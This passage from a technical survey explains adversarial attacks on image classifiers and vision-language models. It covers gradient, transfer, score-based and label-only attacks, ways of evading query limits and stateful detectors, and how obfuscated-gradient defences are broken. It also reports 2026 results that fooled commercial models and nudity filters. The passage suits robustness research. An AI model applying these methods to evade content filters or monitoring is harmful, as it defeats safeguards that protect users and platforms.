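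The loss has many local maxima, points from which no small step raises it further, and a single run may stop at a poor one. The attacker therefore restarts the attack from several random points and succeeds if any run produces a wrong label. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of restarts on an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD.

| Attack | Steps | Runs | Gradients computed per image | Accuracy of the network |
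|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An evaluator who used only the single-step attack would have reported an error rate of 4.4% on attacked images, but the strongest attack in the table produced a rate of 10.7%. The gap was wider on a CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy with ε = 8 was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

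Adding steps and restarts eventually stops improving the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each of a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, and so called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, which even many restarts would be unlikely to find. The conjecture also depends on the gradient being informative, which some defences prevent.

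Their experiments also show limits to the linear explanation. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations resembled that gradient less.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The minimum-change attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much faster one that treats the network as linear and corrects the result.

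If a two-class classifier has the score g(x) = w · x + b, its boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. The shortest path to that surface runs straight along w, and the perturbation that just reaches it is

δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖₂² is about 0.307. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore reaches the boundary when every value moves by about 0.016, or four brightness levels out of 255.

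For a neural network, DeepFool computes the gradient of g at the current image, uses it in place of w, moves to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each competing class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the size of the difference between their gradients, then moves towards the nearest. Because this often ends almost exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough, but they don't claim that the result is the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

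On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, Szegedy's method more than 50 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method 0.18 seconds. The size comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is meant for the ℓ∞ norm. Measured by that norm, its perturbations were about three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than about five times.

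*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) later added random restarts to the same general approach. Each restart begins at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far, which lets the search explore other parts of the boundary. Restarts help most against models trained for robustness.

#### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted an attack strong enough to expose weak defences, even at a high computing cost. Theirs finds an image x′ with a chosen wrong label t by minimising

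‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · h(x′)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second, h, is a penalty that falls as x′ gets closer to being classified as t, and the constant λ balances the two. They compared seven versions of h and three ways of keeping pixel values valid. Three of their choices make up most of the attack's design.

**The loss uses scores before softmax.** A network's last layer produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner defined their penalty on the logits Z:

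h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the margin by which the highest competing logit exceeds t's. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero when t's logit matches that competitor. A larger κ makes the search continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake. In a test on 1,000 digits with randomly chosen target labels, the logit version always succeeded, while the same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded 44% of the time. Probabilities work less well because softmax flattens out when a network is confident. Near an ordinary image, the average gradient of one probability-based loss was about a millionth, but close to the adversarial example it was about a half.

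Carlini and Wagner set the constant λ with 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest value that worked. If λ is too small, the attack keeps the perturbation small but never changes the label. If it is too large, the attack takes the quickest route to the new label and makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Losses based on probabilities make λ harder to set, because a value large enough to get the attack moving at the original image is far too large near the boundary.

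**A change of variables keeps the pixels valid.** Every brightness value must lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing each pixel as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and searching over v, which can be any number. When v is 0 the pixel is 0.5, when v is 3 it is 0.9975, and no v puts it outside the range. Clipping the pixels instead can leave the search stuck, because the gradient vanishes once a value has gone past the limit.

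Each of the 20 rounds used 10,000 gradient steps, so one image could need 200,000 steps, although 1,000 per round usually came within 5% of the best result. The perturbations were sometimes so small that they stopped working when pixels were rounded to whole brightness levels, and the attack then needed a further search to make them work again. In an extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could change a network's label by altering only the last bit of each pixel value.

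They also made versions for the other two norms. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes them, the ℓ∞ version penalises only the largest changes and lowers its limit until no solution remains. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least, until too few unfrozen pixels remain to change the label.

### A few pixels, or one pattern for many images

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, was an earlier method for changing as few pixels as possible. According to Carlini and Wagner's summary, it uses gradients to estimate how each pair of pixels affects the target label's score and the combined scores of all the other labels. It considers only pairs that raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the others, changes the pair with the largest product of the two effects, and repeats until the label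 changes or it reaches a limit. The search scales badly because a digit of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs, while a 299-by-299 colour image has 36 billion pairs of values. Carlini and Wagner described their ℓ0 attack as the first published to achieve targeted misclassification on ImageNet.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the labels of many different images. In the linear example, δ = ε · sign(w) is universal because it doesn't depend on x and shifts every image's score by the same 0.95. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, so the attacker has to find a pattern that raises the average loss over a sample of images. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) illustrates one approach, which is to train a second network to turn random noise into such a pattern. Applying the pattern then takes a single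 addition and no further gradients, which suits an attacker who can't see the input in advance.

### Which method suits which test

| Method | What it optimises | Main cost per image | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | The loss within an ℓ∞ budget, in one step | 1 gradient | A quick check, or producing many examples cheaply |
| PGD | The loss within a fixed budget | Steps × runs, from a few to thousands of gradients | Measuring robust accuracy |
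| DeepFool | The distance to the nearest wrong label | Usually under 3 iterations, with a gradient for each class considered | Comparing how close models' decision boundaries lie to their data |
| Carlini–Wagner | The distance to a chosen label, plus a penalty on the logits | Up to about 200,000 gradients | Finding very small targeted perturbations |
| Saliency map | The number of pixels changed | 2 gradients and a search over pairs for each change | Small images, when the attacker may alter only a few pixels |
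| Universal perturbation | The average loss over many images | A long search once, then almost nothing | Attackers who must prepare before they see the input |

The choice of attack can change a study's conclusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient-sign images and measured its robustness during training with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

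The best loss also depends on the search method. Carlini and Wagner found cross-entropy a poor choice for minimum-change attacks, but Mądry and colleagues got similar results with cross-entropy and the logit loss when they ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 45.8% under cross-entropy and 46.8% under the logit loss. This is likely because PGD under the ℓ∞ norm has no λ to set and uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Evaluators can avoid relying on one choice of loss by using AutoAttack, a fixed combination of complementary attacks.

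### Tests from 2025 and 2026

PGD is still used as a test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the course of a PGD attack gives more information than its outcome. He trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing, some with adversarial training, and attacked them with 20 steps of size ε/4. The loss levelled off before the last step, which suggests that 20 steps were enough for these models. Networks with very different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradients, so neither measure could replace robust accuracy. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished the networks better. The networks had only two convolutional layers, and larger ones may behave differently.

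The same attack works on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice is a classification over the vocabulary. The attacker can therefore add up the losses for the tokens of the correct answer and backpropagate through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD against two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on a standard set of questions about photographs. The attack made both models less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially at larger budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores don't predict robustness. The smaller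 drop may not reflect greater robustness, however, because Llama 3.2 Vision had fewer correct answers to lose and PGD may have been less suited to attacking it.

Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and outsiders cannot run PGD directly on the leading commercial models because their weights are secret.

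## Attacks without access to the model's gradient

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can use the gradient of a different model to perturb an input, then submit that input to the target in the hope that it fools both. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different inputs and work out from its outputs which changes help. Querying is usually more reliable, but the model's owner may notice it.

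### Attacking a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or another gradient attack on a surrogate that does the same task as the target, then submits the result. If no suitable public model exists, the attacker can train a surrogate on the target's own answers. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed how to do this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), using only the labels that the target returns:

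1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Ask the target to label each one.
3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
4. For each input, compute the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave. Create a new input by moving every value a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the set, and return to step 3 until the surrogate agrees with the target often enough.

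Step 4 places new queries where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's answers help locate its decision boundary. But the set doubles in every round, so n inputs and ρ rounds take n · 2^ρ queries. A hundred inputs take 800 queries after three rounds and 51,200 after nine. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by letting the set double for only the first σ rounds, then adding κ randomly selected inputs per round. The total becomes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same hundred inputs take 3,200 queries after nine rounds.

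Only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the target can be a decision tree or another model with no gradient. With 800 queries per target, Papernot's team got a model on Amazon's cloud service to misclassify 96.19% of the team's adversarial examples, and one on Google's service to misclassify 88.94%. These were fairly easy targets. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that customers trained the Google service on their own data, and that Papernot's team had used small datasets such as handwritten digits. Papernot's team also counted any wrong label as a success.

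Targeted attacks transfer less easily, especially to models trained on large collections of photographs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Yanpei Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several surrogates at once, called an ensemble. A perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities. Liu's team made their examples without querying the target, a commercial classifier from Clarifai. According to Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted examples transferred to it.

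### Why attacks transfer

Ambra Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The linear approximation from earlier sections helps to explain both. If the attacker moves a distance ε (in the ℓ2 norm) along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇L_target‖₂ · cos θ

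where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The size of the target's gradient measures its vulnerability, since a white-box attacker would gain ε · ‖∇L_target‖₂. The cosine is the share of this gain that the transfer attacker keeps. If it is 0.3, the attacker needs about 3.3 times the budget to get the same effect.

The surrogate's complexity affects how useful its gradient is. A very flexible model's loss can change sharply between nearby inputs, so its gradient partly reflects chance details of the model's training. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks tend to transfer better from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss is smoother. The most accurate surrogate on ordinary images is therefore not always the best choice.

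Separately trained models may have similar gradients because, on the feature account of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, models trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that some of the shared features are visible to people. They optimised a random image until several surrogates matched it to a sentence about a named person smoking, and a smoking figure and fragments of the words appeared in the image. They conclude that their attacks transfer because the attacks manipulate concepts that many models share. However, the image did not have to stay close to an original, so the result is weaker evidence about perturbations within a small budget.

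### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Most vision-language models use an image encoder to turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Many open models use a version of CLIP, a public network, for this step. CLIP represents images and captions as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. An attacker can use CLIP as a surrogate for a commercial model's encoder without knowing what that encoder is.

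Zhang and colleagues did this with ordinary PGD and an ensemble of CLIP models. Writing f(x) for the embedding that model f gives to image x, and t for an image of what the target should perceive, they looked for the perturbation that maximises

Σ over f of cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The researchers altered portraits of ten public figures to make 90 images, each meant to be identified as another of the ten, with ε = 8/255 and 15,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. With ε = 4/255, they almost never named the intended person. Prominent text also made the attack harder, and for pictures of medicine packets the researchers had to raise ε to 32/255. Some perturbations were noticeable even at 8/255.

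The same method worked on two commercial classifiers that detect nudity. Both had flagged ten explicit photographs with an average confidence above 98%, but neither flagged any of the 100 altered versions.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used a more elaborate attack with five surrogates and ε = 16/255. It matches the embeddings of the whole image and of groups of small patches, and it averages gradients over copies with different brightness and colour balance. In August 2026, they tested it on 1,000 pairs of images. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o rated the target model's captions for the altered image and the intended image as at least 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easier than making a model name a particular person. The success rate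 was between 55.7% and 61.4% on three GPT-5.6 models, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

On GPT-5.6 Sol, the new attack succeeded 61.4% of the time, while an earlier attack with the same surrogates and budget succeeded 31.5% of the time. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) argues that attacks transfer less well to commercial models because those models differ more from the surrogates, a difference that better attacks can partly overcome.

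Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred image-and-text attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. In tests by Jia and colleagues, attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and less often against Opus 5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 77.6%. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't prevent these attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an older attack succeeded 27.7% of the time against the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 and 51.1% against the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6.

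Jia and colleagues also cleaned the images before submitting them to six commercial models. Without cleaning, the attack's average success rate on 100 pairs was 85.5%. JPEG compression reduced it to 80.3%, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood to 60.5%, and a learned cleaning network to 58.7%. An attacker who designed the perturbation to survive these steps would probably succeed more often.

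### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient directly, most obviously by central differences. The attacker records the score with one pixel value raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount from the original, and divides the difference in scores by the difference between the two pixel values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take more than ten million. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its services after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient would have cost about $1,280.

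*ZOO* (2017) uses zeroth-order optimisation, which relies on a function's values but not its derivatives. It estimates the gradient for only a few pixel values at a time, updates those values and moves on to others. With this method, an attack of the Carlini–Wagner type on a black-box model had a success rate close to the white-box version's, though it needed more iterations.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the pixels at once. The attacker generates m random noise patterns u₁, …, uₘ, adds each to the image and also subtracts it, and combines the resulting scores:

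g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) · Σⱼ [ P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ) ] · uⱼ

P is the probability of the label the attacker wants, and σ is the size of the noise. Each bracket measures how much P rises along one random direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions that raise P more. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the sign of g.

The researchers used 50 queries per gradient estimate, two for each of 25 directions. The gradient has 268,203 entries, so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would typically be only about 0.01. The method can still work because the errors in successive estimates are mostly unrelated and tend to cancel, while the small correct components add up. The attack succeeded against Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with randomly chosen target labels and ε = 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm. It took a median of 11,550 queries,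 or about 231 steps.

Some services return scores for only a few top labels, which may not include the attacker's target label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of the target class. Their attack gradually reduces the permitted distance from the original image while keeping the target label among those returned, and takes gradient steps in between to raise that label's score. They used it on Google Cloud Vision, starting from a photograph of a dog and ending with a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The final permitted distance was ε = 0.1.

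### Square Attack and random search

An attacker doesn't need to estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if it helps. Their measure of progress is the margin, the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
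2. Choose a square at a random position and set the shift of each colour channel within it to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with progressively smaller squares until the label changes or the query limit is reached.

With a limit of 10,000 queries and an image 299 pixels wide, the squares start at 67 pixels across and shrink to 4. Almost every value in the perturbation stays at the maximum size allowed, because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually end up there.

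Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters across the image. A compact block of altered pixels completely covers more filter positions than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, successful attacks took an average of 73 queries with uniformly coloured squares and 401 with scattered pixels with independent random signs. On a third network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

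Random search can compete with white-box attacks even on robust models. With 20,000 queries and 50 restarts per image, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues to 88.25% at ε = 0.3; the best white-box attack at the time had reduced it to 88.13%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly because defences that hide the gradient don't stop it.

### Attacks that use only the label

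Small changes to a correctly classified image rarely change its label, so decision-based attacks start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, can start from noise or a photograph of something else. The attacker repeatedly takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original about the same, then a small step towards the original, and keeps each step only if the label remains wrong. The image thus moves along the decision boundary to a point close to the original.

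The Boundary Attack learns little from each random step. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright (2019), uses the labels to estimate the direction of the gradient at the boundary:

1. Search by repeated halving along the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query many slightly noisy copies of this image. Give each noise pattern a weight of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original label, and average the weighted patterns.
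3. Move in the direction of this average, away from the region with the original label, then return to step 1.

Noise patterns that point across the decision boundary get the opposite sign from those that point back, so their signed average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. Far from the boundary, every noisy copy of the input would get the same label, and the average would not indicate the boundary's direction.

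Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score. They added noise to the current image 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the desired label, since an image well inside the target class keeps its label more often than one near the edge. Each gradient estimate needed this count at 50 points, or 2,500 queries. The median attack took 2.7 million queries. Later decision-based attacks need fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) estimates that they need thousands, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks.

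### Why query counts seldom compare

The table gives ImageNet results for attacks on Inception v3. The NES rows come from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, and the other rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The medians for Square Attack and SimBA, another random-search method, cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | What the target returns | Goal | Norm and budget | Success rate | Median queries |
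|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All scores | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, partial information | Top label and its score | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES, label only | Top label | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 90% | 2,700,000 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | ℓ2, 5 | 92.9% | 385 |
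| SimBA | All scores | Any wrong label | ℓ2, 5 | 64.5% | 564 |

In a direct comparison of untargeted attacks on one network, Square Attack averaged 197 queries and the next most efficient attack averaged 424. Square Attack's query count is 480 times lower than the one reported for NES on that network with the same norm and budget, but this is partly because Square Attack could stop at any wrong label, while NES had to produce one particular label out of a thousand.

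Attacks that use different norms are even harder to compare. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues claimed that NES needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO, but said they couldn't compare the two directly. ZOO looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation, whereas the NES attack stops as soon as it succeeds within a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

Average query counts over successful attacks can also favour the weaker method, because they exclude the difficult images on which it fails. On ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 norm, SimBA averaged 582 queries and Square Attack 616, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on only 0.7%. On the images where both attacks and a third method succeeded, SimBA averaged 563 queries and Square Attack 287. Query counts for surrogate attacks leave out the computation needed to train the surrogate.

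### Limiting and detecting queries

A service can limit how many queries each customer sends. At a limit of 1,000 a day, the median label-only attack in the table would take more than seven years. With full scores, the targeted NES attack would take 12 days, and Square Attack would usually finish within the first day. A limit therefore works much better if the service also withholds its scores, though legitimate customers may need them.

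Some defences return scores but make them less useful to an attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the model's logits by a random factor before it computes probabilities. This leaves the top label unchanged, but an attacker cannot tell whether a score fell because of the perturbation or the factor. For example, if two labels have logits of 2 and 1, the top label's probability is 0.73, and a factor of 1.5 raises it to 0.82 with no change to the image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also target score-based attacks. A defence that changes only the scores does not protect against attackers who use only the labels or attackers who use a surrogate model.

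Stateful detection looks for attacks in the sequence of queries. The service stores a compact record of each recent input and flags new inputs that are too similar to earlier ones. Ordinary customers rarely send thousands of nearly identical pictures, but decision-based attackers often need tens of thousands, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). The noise in the NES attack had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a brightness level, so its queries would be almost exact duplicates.

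Attackers can also adapt to detectors that reject queries too similar to earlier ones. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Ryan Feng and colleagues first probed a detector to find how similar two queries could be before it rejected one. They then adjusted the noise and step sizes of existing attacks to stay below that threshold. Against recent detectors, this raised success rates from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries among them, which defeats any detector that examines each account separately.

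Transfer attacks avoid the problem almost entirely, because the target may receive only the finished image. If that image fails, the attacker can make another from a different source or target image. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test these variants through a model's programming interface or a private social media account, and publish only one that works.

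## Obfuscated gradients and how attackers get round them

An attacker who can read every weight of a model may still find its gradient useless. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value before classifying the image, backpropagation gives a gradient of zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point. The attacker could use a surrogate model or query the target instead, but can often recover a useful gradient.

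### Masked gradients and real robustness

A model is robust at an input if no perturbation within the budget changes the label the model gives. In a model with gradient masking, some perturbations within the budget do change the label, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term and gave the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the stored training image most similar to the input and copies its label. A tiny change to the input hardly ever changes which stored image is nearest, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. But an attacker can build a smooth version of the classifier, for example one in which every stored image votes and closer images count for more. Adversarial examples for the smooth version often work against the original too.

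The same paper compared two digit classifiers trained on fast-gradient-sign images, one with a budget of 0.15 and the other with 0.3. The researchers attacked both with a budget of 0.3. Against the first classifier, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10.12% of images when it used the classifier's own gradient and on 38.54% when it used a surrogate's. The surrogate attack succeeded almost four times as often despite using less information about the classifier, so the classifier's own gradient must have been misleading. Against the second classifier, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, which is consistent with real robustness, at least to single-step attacks.

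Training can obfuscate a classifier's gradients even when nobody intended it to. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that training on single-step attacks can make the loss curve sharply around each data point, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the single-step fast gradient sign method and the multi-step PGD attack raised the loss by similar amounts early in training. Later, PGD raised it far more at ε = 8/255, because the single-step method no longer found the damaging directions.

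Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They found it in seven of the nine defences they studied from one 2018 conference.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. It changes how a network trains by adding a temperature T to the softmax of the logits z:

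softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Use this network to label the training images with probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

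Defensive distillation appeared to work very well. With T = 100, the success rate of the saliency map attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

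Papernot and colleagues explained the effect by deriving that, if the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They supposed that the weights preserve this lower sensitivity when T returns to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis. The argument is weak because it assumes that the logits stay fixed. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to make confident predictions. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the total size of the logits in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

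#### How saturation erases the gradient

If only two labels matter and the true label's logit leads by m, the true label's probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the cross-entropy loss changes with m at a rate of 1 − p. In an ordinary network with m = 4, that rate is about 0.018, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises m to 400 and lowers the rate to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit floating-point format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the rate to zero, and every pixel's gradient becomes zero too.

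The designers' own measurements fit this account. In the distilled network, 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 in the undistilled network. The designers took these tiny gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. In the example, this returns m to 4 and the rate to 0.018. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so the label stays the same. Carlini and Wagner did this in a modified saliency map attack, which also changed one pixel at a time and chose each pixel by a simpler rule. On digits with T = 100, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, compared with a success rate of 86% against a network without distillation. The comparison isn't entirely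 fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

Carlini and Wagner's later attack, described above, avoids the problem because its loss uses the logits directly. They reported that it succeeded on every image under all three norms. For a random target label, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 2.2 on distilled digit networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 on distilled networks and 0.33 on ordinary ones. Distillation made the perturbations somewhat larger, but 0.60 is about a third of the ℓ2 size of a change of eight levels to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image.

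Further evidence against the defence is that raising the temperature only made the older attack fail more often. In the original tests on digits, that attack's success rate fell steadily from 91% at T = 1 to 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, temperature had no visible effect on the size of the perturbation (a correlation of −0.05).

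An attacker doesn't need the distilled network's weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to such a network. When the method was applied to a surrogate trained on the network's answers, the resulting inputs fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures tested. Carlini and Wagner found that the direct fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. In 2017, a follow-up paper, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a new variant.

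### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients and give a remedy for each.

| Kind | What the attacker finds | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The gradient is missing or wrong | Operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or numerical instability | Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) |
| Stochastic | The gradient changes each time the attacker computes it | Random changes to the input or the network | Expectation over Transformation (EOT) |
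| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient is close to zero or enormous | A long loop of computation in front of the classifier | Reparameterisation |

Defensive distillation came before this scheme. Its gradient vanishes, but it fits the first row better than the third because numerical rounding causes this, not a long computation. Gradients can also be wrong even when every operation has a derivative. For example, a detector might measure an input's distance to its nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbours, but other images become the nearest ones as the input moves.

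### BPDA for shattered gradients

Many defences place a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the complete system computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor might round the pixel values, compress the image or remove noise. Because it should leave an honest image recognisable, its output is close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, and the attacker uses this in place of the derivative of g:

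∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies this gradient to the original image as if the preprocessor weren't there.

For example, suppose a system takes a single number as input, rounds it to the nearest tenth and subtracts the result from 0.55 to get a score. A positive score means the correct label, and a negative score means the wrong one. The attacker starts at 0.54, which the system rounds to 0.5, giving a score of +0.05.

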